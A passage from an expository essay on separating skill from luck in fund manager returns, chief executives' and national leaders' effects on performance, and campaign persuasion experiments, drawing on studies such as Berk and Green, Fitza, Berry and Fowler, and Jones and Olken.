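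Fund records can also mislead because of which funds get into the data. Companies often run new funds privately and open them to the public only if the early returns are attractive. Fama and French reduced this problem by leaving out each fund until it held $5 million.

Their test may have been too strict. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that its random draws often gave short-lived funds even fewer months than they really had. Very short records produce extreme results by chance, so the simulated funds set too high a standard for real ones. Harvey and Liu also tried the test on artificial data in which 9 of 186 funds were truly skilled, with alphas averaging about 4.5 percent a year. With five years of data, the test detected skill in at most 15 percent of trials, even when set to allow false alarms 10 percent of the time.

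An improved version that used only funds with complete records still succeeded in only about 22 percent of trials. In those trials, the best skilled fund had an average alpha of 11.1 percent and the best unskilled fund had 13.6 percent, so the fund with the highest alpha was often just lucky. A rival method from 2006 made the opposite error and found skill where there was none. Harvey and Liu think the truth about real funds lies somewhere between the two methods' results.

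### Skill that fund investors never see

Investors' returns may be a poor measure of fund managers' skill. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, Berk and Green (2004) proposed a model in which managers differ in ability but their investors all do equally well. Investors move money into funds that have done well, and each extra dollar is harder to invest profitably because large trades move prices and good ideas run out. Investors keep adding money until the fund's expected return after fees is no better than the market's.

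Berk and van Binsbergen write the alpha on the money a manager actively invests as *a* − *bq*, where *a* is the alpha on the first dollar, *q* is the amount invested, and *b* is how quickly the alpha falls as *q* grows. The manager's profit is *q*(*a* − *bq*), which peaks at *a*²/4*b* when *q* = *a*/2*b*. The manager puts any remaining money into an index fund.

Suppose two managers each charge a 1 percent fee and each lose one percentage point of alpha for every $100 million they actively invest.

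| | Good manager | Better manager |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha on the first dollar | 10% | 20% |
| Amount actively invested | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Value added per year | $25 million | $100 million |
| Total size of fund | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Fund's alpha before the fee | 1% | 1% |
| Fund's alpha after the fee | 0% | 0% |

The better manager adds four times as much value and collects four times as much in fees. But the two funds have the same alpha, so a researcher who looked only at percentage returns would find no difference in skill.

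In his first five years running Fidelity's Magellan fund, Peter Lynch beat his benchmark by 2 percent a month with about $40 million. In his last five years, he beat it by only 0.2 percent a month, but the fund had grown to over $10 billion. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that the value he added rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, although his percentage returns alone suggest that he lost most of his skill.

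They applied this measure, a fund's alpha before fees multiplied by its size, to nearly 6,000 funds between 1977 and 2011. The average fund added $3.2 million a year. The median fund lost about $20,000 a month, and only 43 percent of funds were estimated to have added value, but skilled managers controlled most of the money. The $3.2 million average gives more weight to funds that lasted longer. Counting every fund equally cuts it by about half, because unskilled managers go out of business sooner.

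Funds in the top tenth by past record went on to add about $2 million a month, and the differences between funds lasted for up to ten years. This persistence is the strongest evidence in these studies that some funds have skill, because luck would not persist like this. A fund's total fees predicted its later value added better than its past value added did, which suggests that investors can recognize good managers. Even so, the average alpha after fees was indistinguishable from zero.

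Fama and French reject the idea that investors break even. The funds in their data, weighted by size, trailed their benchmarks by 0.8 to 1 percent a year after fees. Part of the disagreement is about the benchmark. Berk and van Binsbergen compared funds with index funds that people could buy at the time, while Fama and French used theoretical portfolios that ignore trading costs and that no index fund offered in the early years. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, also argues that Berk and Green's model mishandles funds whose investment returns move them away from their ideal size.

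These objections do not affect the main point, since both sides find skill before fees and neither finds that the average investor profits from it. A manager's greater skill can therefore produce many more dollars without raising the returns of the fund's customers.

### Intelligence test scores in Finland

Professional managers are a select group, so their records cover a restricted range of ability. Finland has data on a much wider range of people, because nearly every man of draft age takes an intelligence test. *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012) matched two decades of these scores with records of share trading.

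Men with high scores were better at choosing shares and at timing their trades. They were also less prone to the common mistake of selling winning shares too early and holding on to losing ones. *Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?*, an earlier version of the study, reported that the shares high scorers bought earned up to 11 percent more per year than those bought by men with below-average scores, after adjusting for wealth, age and how often the men traded.

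This is a large effect for a market that supposedly leaves little reward for skill. But the figure is the top of a range, and it covers only the shares the men bought, where the advantage was greatest, not their whole portfolios. The comparison also includes many amateurs who made avoidable mistakes. Greater skill may therefore help ordinary investors a lot and professionals much less, since professionals have mostly stopped making those mistakes.

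High scorers on IQ tests also did better by not paying managers to try to beat the market. Grinblatt, Ikäheimo and colleagues (2012) found in *IQ and Mutual Fund Choice* that high scorers were less likely to own actively managed funds and preferred funds with the lowest fees.

### Many small bets

Professional investors can repeat a tiny edge, as card counters do. The investment researcher Richard Grinold expressed the benefit in 1989 as

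information ratio = skill per bet × √breadth.

The information ratio is a fund's average yearly lead over its benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that lead. Skill per bet is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and what happens, and breadth is the number of independent bets per year.

An investor with a skill of 0.1 who makes 25 bets a year has an information ratio of 0.1 × √25, or 0.5. A second investor with a skill of 0.02 who makes 10,000 bets a year has a ratio of 0.02 × √10,000, or 2. If each bet is a guess about whether a share will beat its benchmark, the first investor is right 55 percent of the time and the second 51 percent. Assuming that results follow a bell curve, the first will trail the benchmark in about 31 percent of years and the second in about 2 percent.

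Making more independent bets also makes skill easier to detect. Harvey and Liu note that, for a given information ratio, the ratio of a fund's lead over its benchmark to the standard error of that lead grows with the square root of time. A fund with an information ratio of 0.5 would typically need 16 years to build a lead twice its standard error, while a fund with a ratio of 2 would need one year. Even this threshold is too low for testing thousands of funds, since about 70 of 3,000 unskilled funds would pass it by luck. A few months of live trading by an AI model would reveal little about its skill unless the model made many independent bets.

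A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of the 10,000 bets would cut the information ratio from 2 to 0.2. Investors can reduce the correlation by betting on some shares to rise and others to fall, so that market-wide movements largely cancel out.

### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, the investment firm James Simons founded, runs a fund called Medallion. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* describes the fund as holding thousands of short-term positions, some betting that prices will rise and others that they will fall. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, it earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and did not lose money in any of those 31 years. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that it still earned 35 to 40 percent a year after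 very high fees.

A fund can raise its returns without skill by borrowing money to invest, but borrowing also makes its losses larger. Neither borrowing nor luck can easily explain Medallion's high returns with no losing year. By Grinold's formula, a fund with an information ratio of 2 would have about an even chance of beating its benchmark 31 years in a row, while a fund with a ratio of 0.5 would have a chance of about one in 90,000. Medallion's record is therefore strong evidence that the ordinary fund managers in Fama and French's data did not come close to the best possible performance.

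Medallion's methods seem to work only with a limited amount of money. PWL Capital (2020) reports that $100 invested in 1988 would have become $398.7 million by 2018, before fees. At that rate, $10 million would have become about $40 trillion, more than the value of all American shares at the time. According to 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, Medallion closed to outside investors, in 1993 or 2003 depending on the account, and appears to pay out large sums every year to keep its size constant. Because new money couldn't flow in, its returns after fees did not fall to zero as they do in Berk and Green's model.

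Renaissance's other funds have done much worse than Medallion. In Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*, the finance professor Bradford Cornell calls their returns "relatively mundane", and in early 2020 they trailed Medallion by 17 to 19 percentage points. The same firm ran all the funds, so its success seems to depend on particular opportunities as well as general skill at investing.

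Outsiders can't determine what those opportunities are. Medallion's yearly returns became public through a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, but Renaissance's employees are legally required to keep its methods secret. Its advantage might come from better predictions, better data, cheaper trading or a combination of these. Secrecy protects the profits, because rivals who learned the methods would make the same trades and move the prices. Other traders with a similar edge would have the same reason to keep quiet and to invest only their own money. If they did, their results would not appear in any database of funds.

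## Statistical estimates of how much chief executives matter

An investor can compare her returns with an index fund's, but a chief executive has no such benchmark, because nobody knows how the company would have done under someone else. Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing the people who ran the same company at different times.

### Dividing up the variation in profits

Most of these studies measure performance by return on assets, which is a year's profit as a percentage of the value of everything the company owns. Researchers first predict this figure from the calendar year, since a recession hurts almost every company, and then add the industry, the company and finally the identity of the chief executive. The *CEO effect* is the additional variance explained by that last step.

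In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) analyzed the variance in 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 American companies between 1993 and 2012. The year accounted for 2.5 percent of the variance, the industry for 9.3 percent, the company for 25.8 percent and the chief executive for 18.0 percent. The remaining 44.4 percent was unexplained.

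The CEO effect measures how much results differ between chief executives, not how much chief executives improve those results. If every chief executive doubled their company's profits, the effect would be zero. A few disastrous appointments would raise it.

The order of the steps also affects the estimate. When Quigley and Graffin put the executives first, the executives accounted for 52.8 percent of the variance. Most chief executives in such data run only one company, so it is hard to separate the executive's effect from the company's.

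*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) dealt with this problem by following top managers who moved from one firm to another. If two companies both borrowed more while the same person was in charge, and less before and after, the extra borrowing probably reflects that person's preferences. It found that individual managers accounted for a significant part of the differences in firms' investment, financing and organization, and that managers' differences in style were related to performance.

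Managers who move are not typical, however, because companies usually recruit outsiders who seem to have done well elsewhere. *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* (Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2022) cites a 2008 study by Alison Mackey in which executives who had led several firms showed a larger effect than executives in general.

### Identical executives and a coin

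Even executives of equal ability would show a CEO effect. Suppose two of them run a company for three years each, and a coin toss decides each year whether it earns 10 percent or 4 percent. The first executive gets 10, 10 and 4, averaging 8. The second gets 4, 10 and 4, averaging 6. The six results have a variance of 9. The difference between the two averages accounts for 1 of that 9, so the executives seem to explain 11 percent of the variation.

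Other tosses would give other answers. If the first executive had three good years and the second had three bad ones, they would seem to explain all of it. The average over every possible sequence is 20 percent, leaving out the two in which all six years are the same. In general, if *k* identical executives share *n* years at one company, luck gives them an average CEO effect of

(*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

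With ten years each instead of three, the two executives would seem to explain only about 5 percent.

*The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) tested how much of the measured CEO effect could be due to chance. Fitza kept the real companies and executives' terms but replaced every return on assets with a random number. The random numbers produced an average CEO effect of 13.3 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for the real returns. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent of the variance was clearly due to executives rather than chance.

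Simple arithmetic explains the size of Fitza's result. Quigley and Graffin's data contained 3,627 executives, 2,228 more than the number of companies. Each additional executive lets the method fit a little more noise, and 2,228 divided by the 20,347 observations is 11 percent. Quigley and Graffin also got 11 percent when they repeated Fitza's test without executives who had served for only one year.

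### The reply and the rejoinder

Quigley and Graffin accepted that the usual method picks up noise but argued that two better methods remove it. One is a standard correction for the number of categories in the analysis. The other, multilevel modeling, estimates how much executives' true averages vary after allowing for the scatter of yearly results. In the coin example, luck alone gives a three-year average a variance of 3, so multilevel modeling would attribute only the variance above 3 to executives.

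| Method | CEO effect in real data | CEO effect in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method (Fitza) | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Usual method (Quigley and Graffin) | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Corrected for number of categories | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza does seem to subtract too much. His simulated data were pure noise, whereas year, industry and company account for more than a third of the variance in the real data, leaving less noise that could be mistaken for a CEO effect. By the same arithmetic as before, chance would produce a CEO effect of about 7 percent in the real data, well below 18.

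Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method is used. The random numbers in his first test were independent from year to year, but real luck can last. Suppose we toss the coin once for each executive instead of once a year. One of them may then earn 10 percent three years in a row and the other 4 percent. This would look exactly like a difference in ability, and neither of Quigley and Graffin's methods could separate such luck from ability.

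Quigley and Graffin admit that they did not solve this problem. A new executive may profit from a product that her predecessor developed, or suffer for his mistakes, as Mary Barra did when she inherited General Motors' recall of faulty ignition switches. If such luck is independent of ability, it makes the CEO effect look larger, because the effect is a variance and luck adds to the differences between executives. Quigley and Graffin expect luck to cancel out over many executives, since it can hide a distinctive performance as easily as create one, but that would be true of an average, not a variance.

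The competing estimates also differ less in their effect on profit than in their share of variance. After Quigley and Graffin removed extreme results, return on assets averaged 4.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. If executives account for 3.9 percent of the variance, Fitza's lowest estimate, one who is a standard deviation better than average would raise the return by about 1.5 points, which is about a third more profit at an average company. If they account for 21.8 percent, the increase would be about 3.6 points.

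### Reshuffling leaders' terms

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, found a way to account for luck that lasts. They measured how much of the variation in an outcome the leader's identity seemed to explain. Then they shuffled the order in which each organization's leaders served, keeping the length of every term the same, and measured again. A company with a valuable patent may have ten good years whoever is in charge, and those years will make the reshuffled leaders look important too. There is evidence that the leaders made a difference only if the real terms fit the results better than most reshuffled ones.

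The identity of the mayor seemed to explain 60.8 percent of the variation in employment growth across American cities. But mayors reshuffled into the wrong years explained 60.6 percent on average.

The table gives some of Berry and Fowler's results. The last column shows how often reshuffled terms fitted the data better than the real ones.

| Leaders | Outcome | Variation attributed to leaders | Reshuffled terms that fit better |
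|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, 1876–2010 | Economic growth | 24% | 0.3% |
| In countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | 23% | 5.3% |
| In countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | 0% | 50.6% |
| US governors | Income | 16% | 23.9% |
| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 3.8% |
| US mayors | Employment | 7% | 42.9% |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 0% | 41.1% |
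| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 22% | 3.0% |
| NFL football coaches | Wins | 21% | 1.5% |
| NBA basketball coaches | Wins | 30% | Under 0.1% |

The result was statistically significant for only one of nine business outcomes, cash holdings. If the nine were independent and executives influenced none of them, there would still be a 37 percent chance of at least one significant result. Coaches, by contrast, clearly affected how often their teams won in all six of the sports and leagues that Berry and Fowler studied.

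Berry and Fowler's percentages for leaders are not comparable with the earlier CEO effects, which are shares of variance. In the simulations behind their estimates, a leader effect one-ninth as large as the random noise counts as 10 percent of the variation. As a share of variance, it would be only about 1 percent.

This test should usually have detected an effect on profits as large as Quigley and Graffin's estimate, since it detected much smaller effects in simulations. But the noise in those simulations, unlike the noise in real companies, did not persist from year to year, so the test may be less sensitive than it seems.

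Other researchers still report large effects. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, in *CEO Effects on Firm Value and Its Components*, studied 961 executives over 20 years and judged their results very unlikely to be due to chance. Such claims may warrant some caution, because in Berry and Fowler's simulations a standard significance test found leader effects far too often when good and bad years came in runs.

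Firings can bias the estimates from any of these methods. If boards dismiss executives after bad years, the end of a term will coincide with a change in performance even if the executive didn't cause it. Berry and Fowler found that profits barely affected turnover among chief executives. Coaches were much more likely to lose their jobs after losing games, but simulations suggested that this created few false results.

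### How long a record must be

Showing that leaders matter as a group is easier than showing that a particular leader is good. Berry and Fowler's data cover 17 of Bill Belichick's seasons coaching the New England Patriots. They simulated the history of the NFL 10,000 times with equally able coaches, and a record as good as his over that many seasons appeared only five times, so his success was almost certainly not just luck. But for coaches with four seasons or fewer, even the best record in the league's history could easily have arisen by chance.

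Judging a company's performance also takes a long record. If the top tenth of 1,000 companies were picked at random each year, about 13 companies would be picked at least four times in ten years. Real companies that do well one year are also more likely to do well the next, which makes long runs of success more common. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?*, allowed for this persistence and found many more lasting successes among American companies from 1965 to 2008 than chance would produce. But they suspected that a number of the companies that looked outstanding over five or ten years had just been lucky.

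A company's lasting success may come from a brand or a patent rather than from its chief executive, and the company can keep these when the executive leaves.

### Small differences in talent and large differences in pay

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, showed that the enormous salaries of chief executives at the largest companies could make sense even if the differences in ability between executives were tiny.

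If hiring one candidate rather than another would raise any company's value by 0.1 percent, the better candidate is worth an extra $1 million to a company valued at $1 billion and an extra $500 million to one valued at $500 billion. The largest companies can therefore outbid the others for the most able executives. Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th best executive with the best would raise that company's value by only 0.016 percent, yet the best executive earned more than six times as much as the 250th.

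The economist Sherwin Rosen had made a similar argument in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), which explains how small differences in skill can produce large differences in income. A singer who is slightly better than her rivals can sell recordings to millions of people, few of whom would choose the second-best singer to save a little money. She may therefore earn a hundred times as much as her rivals.

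Gabaix and Landier inferred differences in talent rather than observing them directly, by assuming that companies compete for executives and pay them what they are worth. Their estimate is also hard to reconcile with even the smallest CEO effect, since raising return on assets by 1.5 points would increase a typical company's value by far more than 0.016 percent. Part of the measured effect may be lasting luck, or executives may differ a lot in ways that boards can't foresee, so that pay reflects only the small differences that boards can foresee.

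### A narrow band of candidates

Boards choose chief executives from people who have already succeeded in senior jobs, so the abilities of those they choose probably cover only a small part of the human range. Berry and Fowler point out that if careful hiring leaves only good leaders who perform about equally well, their method will find no effect. Replacing one of those leaders with a random person could still be a disaster. The same may be true of elected leaders in democracies.

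Careful selection can't be the whole explanation, because professional sports teams also choose coaches carefully and the coaches still differ. Perhaps a coach has more control over a team of a few dozen players than an executive has over a company of thousands. League rules that even out talent between teams may also make coaching more important.

Boards also try to match executives to companies. A struggling manufacturer may hire someone good at cutting costs, and a growing software company may hire someone good at developing products. Each might do badly in the other's job. If the matching works, the two may get equally good results, and a study would find little difference between them even though the choice of executive mattered a great deal.

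What an executive's ability can achieve also depends on her freedom to act. Quigley and colleagues found a larger CEO effect in private Swedish companies than in listed ones, even when they compared companies of similar size and profitability in the same industries. They also cite research that found a larger effect in the United States than in Japan, where executives have less discretion. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the effect in the United States had grown over six decades.

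A small CEO effect therefore does not show what a far abler executive could achieve. They might find profitable strategies that nobody in the data has tried, or they might face the same slow suppliers, cautious boards and imitators as everyone else. Studies of executives who die unexpectedly avoid the problem that boards choose when to replace them, but the successors still come from the same narrow group.

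## What happens when a leader dies or falls ill

A leader's death from a heart attack or plane crash usually has nothing to do with how the company or country was doing, whereas a dismissal or election defeat often does. If results change more than they normally do after such a death, the change of leader is the likely reason.

A comparison of results before and after a death measures

change = successor's effect − predecessor's effect − cost of the disruption.

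If an equally good leader replaced one who died, results would not change, even if nobody could do without a leader. An airline that replaces one competent pilot with another will notice no difference, although its planes can't fly without pilots. When a leader falls ill, we can instead compare results with the same leader present and absent.

### Chief executives in the hospital

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (*Do CEOs Matter?*, 2020) matched the hospital records of chief executives with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's 10-day hospital stay reduced the firm's operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of about 8.6 percent to 8.1. Investment also slowed, and financial distress became more likely.

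That is a large effect for ten days, but people usually miss work for much longer than they are in the hospital. Danish employees hospitalized for four to six days missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those not hospitalized.

Poor results might have caused some of the illnesses through stress, and executives might have put off treatment until business was slow. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, and then only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. They found similar effects both times, which is strong evidence that the absences caused the losses.

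Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half as large an effect. A chief executive's illness had a larger effect in family firms and firms without a board, where one person tends to have more power. In an earlier paper with the same title, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) found that performance also fell after the death of a chief executive or a member of the executive's immediate family, but not after the death of a board member. A bereaved executive keeps the job but may be unable to concentrate.

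These results show that firms suffer when their chief executive is away, but not that the executive was especially able. If one person has to approve every contract, that person's long illness will hurt the firm even if many others could do the job equally well.

### Share prices after a sudden death

In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2024), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They focused on the 152 who died with no earlier sign of illness, because investors could not have anticipated these deaths. They left out ten suicides because poor company results might have contributed to them.

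Over the four trading days around the announcement of a leader's death, share prices fell by an average of about 1 percent relative to the market, which could easily be chance. But a tenth of the companies lost at least 13 percent and another tenth gained at least 11 percent, compared with about 6 percent in each direction over an ordinary four-day period. The deaths had large effects that mostly canceled out in the average.

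| Deaths | Average change in share price |
|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |

Some companies' share prices rose when their chief executive died, which could never happen if boards always employed the best available person for the money. Jenter and colleagues conclude that some companies had the wrong chief executive or paid the right one too much. The gains came mainly after the deaths of old, long-serving executives, perhaps because such people are hard to remove.

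Share prices can also fail to reflect an executive's contribution. If a chief executive adds $20 million a year to profits and receives all of it in pay, shareholders lose nothing when she dies. In Berk and Green's model, successful fund managers likewise keep the value they add.

Investors seem to have judged the executives fairly well. Companies whose share prices reacted worst were 8.5 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than similar companies that had not lost their chief executive. Those whose share prices reacted best were 5.7 points less likely to fail. Return on assets hardly changed on average, but it rose or fell by about 1.3 percentage points more than usual. An earlier study by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce found no unusual changes in performance after 109 deaths. Jenter and colleagues found the same on average but attribute it to gains and losses canceling out.

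### Founders of young companies

A founder's death does much more damage to a young firm. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they found these deaths in tax records covering 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015 and counted anyone who owned at least 10 percent of a firm at its founding as an entrepreneur.

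Small startups often closed after such a death. Larger ones mainly grew more slowly, and their sales were on average about 60 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Even firms more than eight years old had a major setback. The University of Warwick's *Entrepreneurs really do matter as study shows 60% sales drop* describes an earlier version of the research, in which employment fell by only about 17 percent. The firms may have lost customers faster than they cut staff.

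Jenter and colleagues cite similar findings for startups in the United States. The early death of a founding team member lastingly reduced a startup's size, productivity and chance of survival. The damage was greater in small teams and in firms that sold to other businesses. The death of an early employee who was not a founder also harmed the startup, but less.

Founders may matter more than hired executives because a new firm has little else to rely on. An established company has written procedures, several managers who know the main customers, and a strategy already under way. In a startup, the founder may be the only person who knows how to fix the product or which supplier will wait for payment. Customers may buy because they trust her, and she may still be deciding what the firm should sell. *Do entrepreneurs matter?*, a summary of the Norwegian research, suggests that much of a firm's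 value is personal to the entrepreneur and disappears with her.

A business can suffer these losses even if its founder was not unusually clever. A plumber of ordinary ability with 200 loyal customers would be hard to replace, even with a better plumber, if the customers didn't know the new one. The founder's shares may also pass to relatives who would rather close the business than run it. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) does attribute the losses to something special about the founders rather than to the change of leadership itself, but that could be intelligence, knowledge, contacts or determination. The effects appeared stronger in industries with more educated workers and more research. Skill may count for more in those industries, or founders there may know more that they have never written down.

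A founder's importance can also fade, and a founder the company once needed to survive may eventually hold it back. Among listed American companies, share prices fell by about 1 percent on average after an executive's sudden death, whether or not the executive was a founder, but they rose when an old founder died.

### National leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied the same idea to countries. They collected data on the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 77 who died in office from accidents or natural causes. They excluded assassinations because unrest could cause both an assassination and an economic decline. For 57 of these deaths, they could compare average economic growth per person in the five years before the year of the death with the five years after it.

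Samora Machel of Mozambique, who died in a plane crash in 1986, is one of Jones and Olken's most striking cases. The economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under his rule and grew by 2.4 percent a year afterwards. One case could be a coincidence, so they asked whether, across all the leaders' deaths they studied, growth changed more than it did at other times.

Growth in these countries varied from year to year with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, or a variance of 36. Averaging over five years divides the variance by 5, and comparing two independent averages doubles it. Luck alone would therefore give the change in growth a variance of

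2 × 36 / 5 = 14.4,

which means that growth typically changes by about 3.8 points between one five-year period and the next. Around the deaths, the variance was 31 percent higher. Suppose that leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation of θ points and that a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. Replacing one leader with another then adds 2θ² to the variance. Setting 2θ² equal to 31 percent of 14.4 gives a θ of about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average would therefore raise growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make a country about 16 percent richer after ten years.

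If leaders had no effect, a result this strong would occur about 6 percent of the time by this test and 2 percent by a second test, which ranked each change against others in the same country. Disruption from the death probably doesn't explain the result, because the average change in growth was almost exactly zero and the estimated effect was about as large when Jones and Olken ignored the first year or two afterward.

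The effect seemed to come from autocracies. The estimated θ was 2.1 points for 29 autocrats, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The evidence was strongest for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Inflation also changed unusually after autocrats died, perhaps because few of them faced an independent central bank. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict, but wars are too rare for this to be conclusive.

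### Doubts about the autocrats

*Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) points out that twenty-two deaths are too few to show that democratic leaders don't matter. With a sample that small, chance typically moves the measured variance up or down by about 30 percent, so an effect as large as the one Jones and Olken found for all leaders could easily go unnoticed. For the same reason, the gap between autocrats and democrats could be due to chance.

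The growth figures are another weakness. Jones and Olken took them from the Penn World Table, which makes national incomes comparable across countries. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) compared two versions of the table that relied on very similar data and methods. Between 1975 and 1999, Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries in one version and the second-fastest in the next. Easterly and Pennings report that when Johnson and colleagues repeated the study of leaders' deaths with the newer version, they found that democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not. Johnson and colleagues warn that the newer figures are not necessarily better.

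The broader finding that leaders affect growth has more support. Easterly and Pennings cite research by Besley and colleagues that also found an effect of leaders' deaths across all the countries in their sample. Berry and Fowler, who reshuffled leaders' terms instead of studying deaths, found an effect too, again mainly outside democracies. The claim about autocrats is therefore plausible, but evidence from deaths alone can't establish it.

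Even if leaders matter in general, it is very hard to tell which ones did well. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) examined 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years and could distinguish the effects of only about 45 from zero. Their best estimates typically credit a leader with about a sixth of the difference between growth under that leader and normal growth. If growth was 3 percentage points above normal, the leader would get credit for about half a point, because the rest probably reflects luck or lasting features of the country. Autocrats were no more common among the 45 than democrats, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that even large effects are hard to detect.

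### What makes one leader better than another

The studies of deaths and the studies of variance both find that some leaders get better results than others, and that one person's record is usually a poor guide to that person's ability. They seem to disagree about chief executives' effect on profits. Berry and Fowler could not distinguish it from luck, while Bennedsen and colleagues found a clear effect using Danish hospital records. Both results could be right, because Berry and Fowler tested whether executives differ from one another, while Bennedsen and colleagues tested whether a firm does worse without its executive.

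None of these studies measured leaders' intelligence. After Machel's death, his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved Mozambique toward free markets and made peace with the rebels Machel had fought. The two men may have differed in their beliefs but not in their ability. A cleverer ruler with Machel's beliefs might have carried out the same policies more efficiently and done even more damage.

The closest evidence on cognitive skill concerns leaders' education. According to Easterly and Pennings, Besley and colleagues found that economic growth was higher under more educated national leaders. In Denmark, a chief executive's hospital stay cost the firm more when the executive was highly educated. But education also reflects family background and specialized knowledge, and highly educated executives may run firms that depend most on one person.

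Power may matter as much as ability. The largest effects tended to appear in family firms, in firms without boards and, in Jones and Olken's data, in countries whose rulers faced no rival parties. Such leaders can act on their bad ideas as well as their good ones. A brilliant minister whom the ruler ignores would have no effect on growth, so her death would not show up in any of these data.

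## Experiments on political persuasion and the pull of election fundamentals

In a democracy, leaders must win an election before they can affect economic growth. Campaigns spend heavily on skilled persuaders, such as speechwriters and advertising experts. But political scientists can often predict the result fairly well before the campaign starts, using facts that these experts can't change.

### What the fundamentals predict

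The main facts that election forecasters call *fundamentals* are the state of the economy, which party already holds the office, and voters' loyalty to their parties. In recent American presidential elections, more than nine in ten voters who called themselves Democrats or Republicans voted for their own party's candidate.

The political scientist Alan Abramowitz forecast presidential elections with a formula based on economic growth in the spring of the election year, the president's approval rating in early summer, and how long the president's party had held the White House. In 2012, the formula predicted 50.6 percent of the two-party vote for Barack Obama, who won 52.0 percent. In 2016, it predicted 51.4 percent for Donald Trump, who won 48.9 percent. The pandemic made the growth figure for 2020 so extreme that Abramowitz left the economy out of his formula.

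Errors of one to three points are less impressive given that both main candidates received between 46 and 54 percent of the two-party vote in every presidential election from 2000 to 2024. Someone who always guessed 50 percent would have done slightly worse than the formula in 2012 and better in 2016. Results this close also mean that nobody has seen how a far better or far worse campaign would do, which is again the problem of range restriction.

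Polls move much more than results do. In 1993, the political scientists Andrew Gelman and Gary King asked *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable When Votes Are so Predictable?* They answered that many people who talk to pollsters in the summer have not yet thought hard about their choice. As these people learn more about the candidates and the economy, they move toward the choice the fundamentals predict. A Democrat who is annoyed with her party's candidate in July may well vote for that candidate in November.

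If Gelman and King are right, the fundamentals decide elections partly because both sides campaign. A candidate who didn't campaign might not benefit from a strong economy. Gelman and other colleagues later argued that some swings in the polls don't reflect real changes in opinion, because people are less willing to answer a pollster when the news is bad for their candidate.

### Experiments on real voters

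Campaigns can measure persuasion by randomly choosing which voters to visit, phone or write to, then surveying both those voters and the ones they left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such field experiments and added nine new ones, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both the earlier experiments and the new ones.

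Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in only two rare circumstances. In the first, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns contacted people long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

Political advertisements do little better. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) summarized the results of 59 randomized experiments in their title, *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

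Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on their own advertisements. Some advertisements worked better than others, but common theories of persuasion were little help in predicting which.

A campaign can gain more from testing than from a persuasion expert's judgment. Working America, which carried out Kalla and Broockman's nine experiments, used early experiments to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polling, experience and intuition. Skill at choosing whom to talk to can have a large effect even when the average effect of a conversation is zero.

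### Why small effects can still matter

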